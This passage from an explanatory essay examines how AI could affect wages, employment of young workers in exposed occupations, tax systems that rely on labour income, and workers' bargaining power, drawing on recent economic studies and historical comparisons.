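Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. If AI multiplies the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they fall by 21%, because the amount of land is fixed. Technology would have to improve by 26% to cancel that.

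Barnett thinks productivity growth may keep wages from falling for many years, since AI would also speed up research, but he does not expect that growth to continue forever. At 1% a year, it would multiply output by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AI would lower wages.

In the past, hunger limited how far wages could fall, because workers who could not eat died and labor became scarcer. AI workers need only electricity and hardware, so that limit would disappear. Suppose a person can do $50 of work a day, and the land that grows his food could instead power machines that do $200 of work a day. The land would rent for about $200 a day, and his wages would not buy enough food to live on. Something similar happened to horses, which had eaten the crops from about a quarter of American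 cropland.

Economists often answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning one at which they are least bad relative to machines. Barnett accepts this, but comparative advantage ensures only that some work will be worth trading, and that work may pay too little to live on.

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses, not results of the formula. The argument about physical limits is persuasive over thousands of years but is little help in predicting wages in 2045. The nearer forecast depends on whether AI systems multiply faster than factories and railways are built and technology improves. Barnett also stresses that people could live well on other income. Restrepo adds that even with scarce land, wages and rents together should not fall. That helps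 people who own land, but tenants receive only the wage, which could still fall.

### Employment since ChatGPT

#### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could speed up, and measures changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

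| Group | Change in employment by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |

Employment of young people in exposed occupations is thus 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no gap. Firms mostly reduced hiring of young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

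The employment gap for young workers remains when technology firms are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

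#### Firms that adopted AI

Humlum and Vestergaard ran a more direct test in Denmark, comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not. They found no effect on earnings or hours up to December 2024, and could rule out average effects above 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

Newer Danish records show a different pattern. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, studied firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They measured each firm's growth in 2021 and 2022, then tested whether adopters fell further below that trend than similar firms without AI. By this measure, adopters' employment was about 6% lower two years after adoption and 11% lower by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time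 staff. Adopters' employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend. Adopters hired fewer people but did not dismiss more, and wages did not change.

Extra time explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all, since the gap was already visible after two years. The central bank's study also covers a firm's whole workforce and counts any use of AI. It does not establish cause, because a firm planning to stay small may adopt AI for that reason. Two years of growth just after the pandemic are also a weak basis for a trend.

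Total employment in Denmark has hardly changed. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, suggested that the people AI-adopting firms would have hired had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). The pattern looks similar in France. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively has not changed by significantly more or less than at other firms.

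#### Unemployment among new graduates

If young people are losing chances in exposed occupations and not finding other work, more of them should be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the official American household survey for June, July and August 2026, the months when most graduates look for a first job. Unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result.

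These findings are compatible with a 19% gap. A graduate whom no software firm hires may still find work as a teacher or a waiter. Young women similarly found other work after the dial telephone was introduced. The survey cannot show whether today's graduates have taken worse jobs.

#### Job flows by industry

Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that were operating before ChatGPT shed jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, but new workplaces added more jobs than were lost. Industries more exposed to language models did not clearly lose more jobs. A one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with an extra loss of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9. New workplaces did not add more jobs in the more exposed industries.

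This is evidence against a sudden shock. In the model, a 50% improvement in computing efficiency that every firm could use at once would cut paid hours by 4.6% immediately, and payrolls show no such drop. If the improvement spreads over seven years instead, the simulated dip is 0.23%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect in the data. The 95% range for the extra loss runs from about −2.6 to +4.8 points, so a substantial effect is possible. Industry totals can also hide a change that falls on one age group, because a firm that hires fewer graduates may be keeping more of its older staff.

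In a review of recent research, Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That caution is fair about the cause of the weaker hiring, but the weaker hiring itself is harder to dismiss because it appears in several countries and in different kinds of data. It also affects later entrants, who did better than incumbents in most of the twentieth-century cases.

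### Taxing income that is not pay

Even if AI eventually replaces most workers, output could be more than enough to support everyone. But governments raise much of their money by taxing pay. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of American federal revenue. Suppose support costs 24% of national income, as in the example in which 40% of pay went to people without work.

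| Labour share | Tax rate if only pay is taxed | Tax rate if all income is taxed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 24% |
| 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 24% | 100% | 24% |
| 10% | impossible | 24% |

A country that kept taxing mainly pay could run out of revenue while getting richer.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour taxes on consumption if AI displaces labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces. These taxes reach owners when they spend their profits. If AI systems instead absorb a growing share of resources, for example because owners put nearly all profits into more data centres, there is less consumption to tax, and governments would have to tax the AI systems.

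Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a forest. Suppose AI capital worth 100 grows by 10% a year before tax. An annual tax of 8% of its value raises 8 in the first year and leaves growth of 2%, so thirty years later it raises about 14. A tax of 2% raises only 2 at first but about 20 after thirty years. A patient country would choose the lower rate, but the later revenue would do little for a worker who loses her job in the first year.

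Older simulations reached mixed conclusions about paying people directly. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff model machines that replace young unskilled workers and help older skilled ones. The young earn and save less, so the next generation has less capital and earns even less. Taxing the older winners to pay the young can leave every generation better off. Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández simulated a universal basic income in 2020 and found that it harmed future generations, because higher taxes discouraged work and investment in skills. The policy looked better when they assumed automation was more likely to put people out of work, mainly as temporary help for those who could not easily retrain. Neither simulation covers an economy in which hardly anyone's labour is needed, where discouraging work would matter much less.

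In 2025 US Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, financed by leading AI companies, that would invest in workers and infrastructure. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on robots, a 32-hour week without loss of pay and a requirement that large companies give workers shares. Critics of a modest robot tax tend to overlook that it would discourage the machines most likely to lower total pay, which are those that barely save firms money. If the tax adds 10% to the cost of a machine, firms will stop buying machines that save them 5% but will still buy those that save them half. It would still be hard to define a robot, especially one made of software.

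Public ownership avoids some of these problems. Restrepo suggests treating compute like land or a natural resource and sharing out its returns. On a small scale, Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Under a 2025 federal law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 6% a year after inflation, that becomes about $2,850 by the age of 18, far too little to serve as an income. A country whose people lose work to AI may also have no AI companies to tax or own.

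### Bargaining power without work

Workers have often won a share of the gains because employers and governments needed them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove this need. They draw a comparison with some oil-rich governments, which neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil rather than taxpayers. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served their people partly because they depended on them for taxes, labour and soldiers, and that this pressure would weaken if machines supplied all three.

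The history of compensation supports the worry, since employers paid the dockworkers, who could close the ports, and nobody paid the tomato pickers.

Other cases are more encouraging. British pensioners do little paid work, yet they receive a far larger share of national income than in 1910, because they vote and because other people expect to grow old. Southern landowners opposed federal welfare less once they no longer needed cotton pickers, though the pickers had allies elsewhere in the country whose own work was still in demand. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil makes dictatorships last longer, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to prevent democracy.

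All these groups lived in societies that still needed most people to work, so they are an imperfect guide to a society that does not. They do suggest that it matters when people secure their share. The dockworkers, for example, made their agreement in 1960, while they were still needed to load ships.
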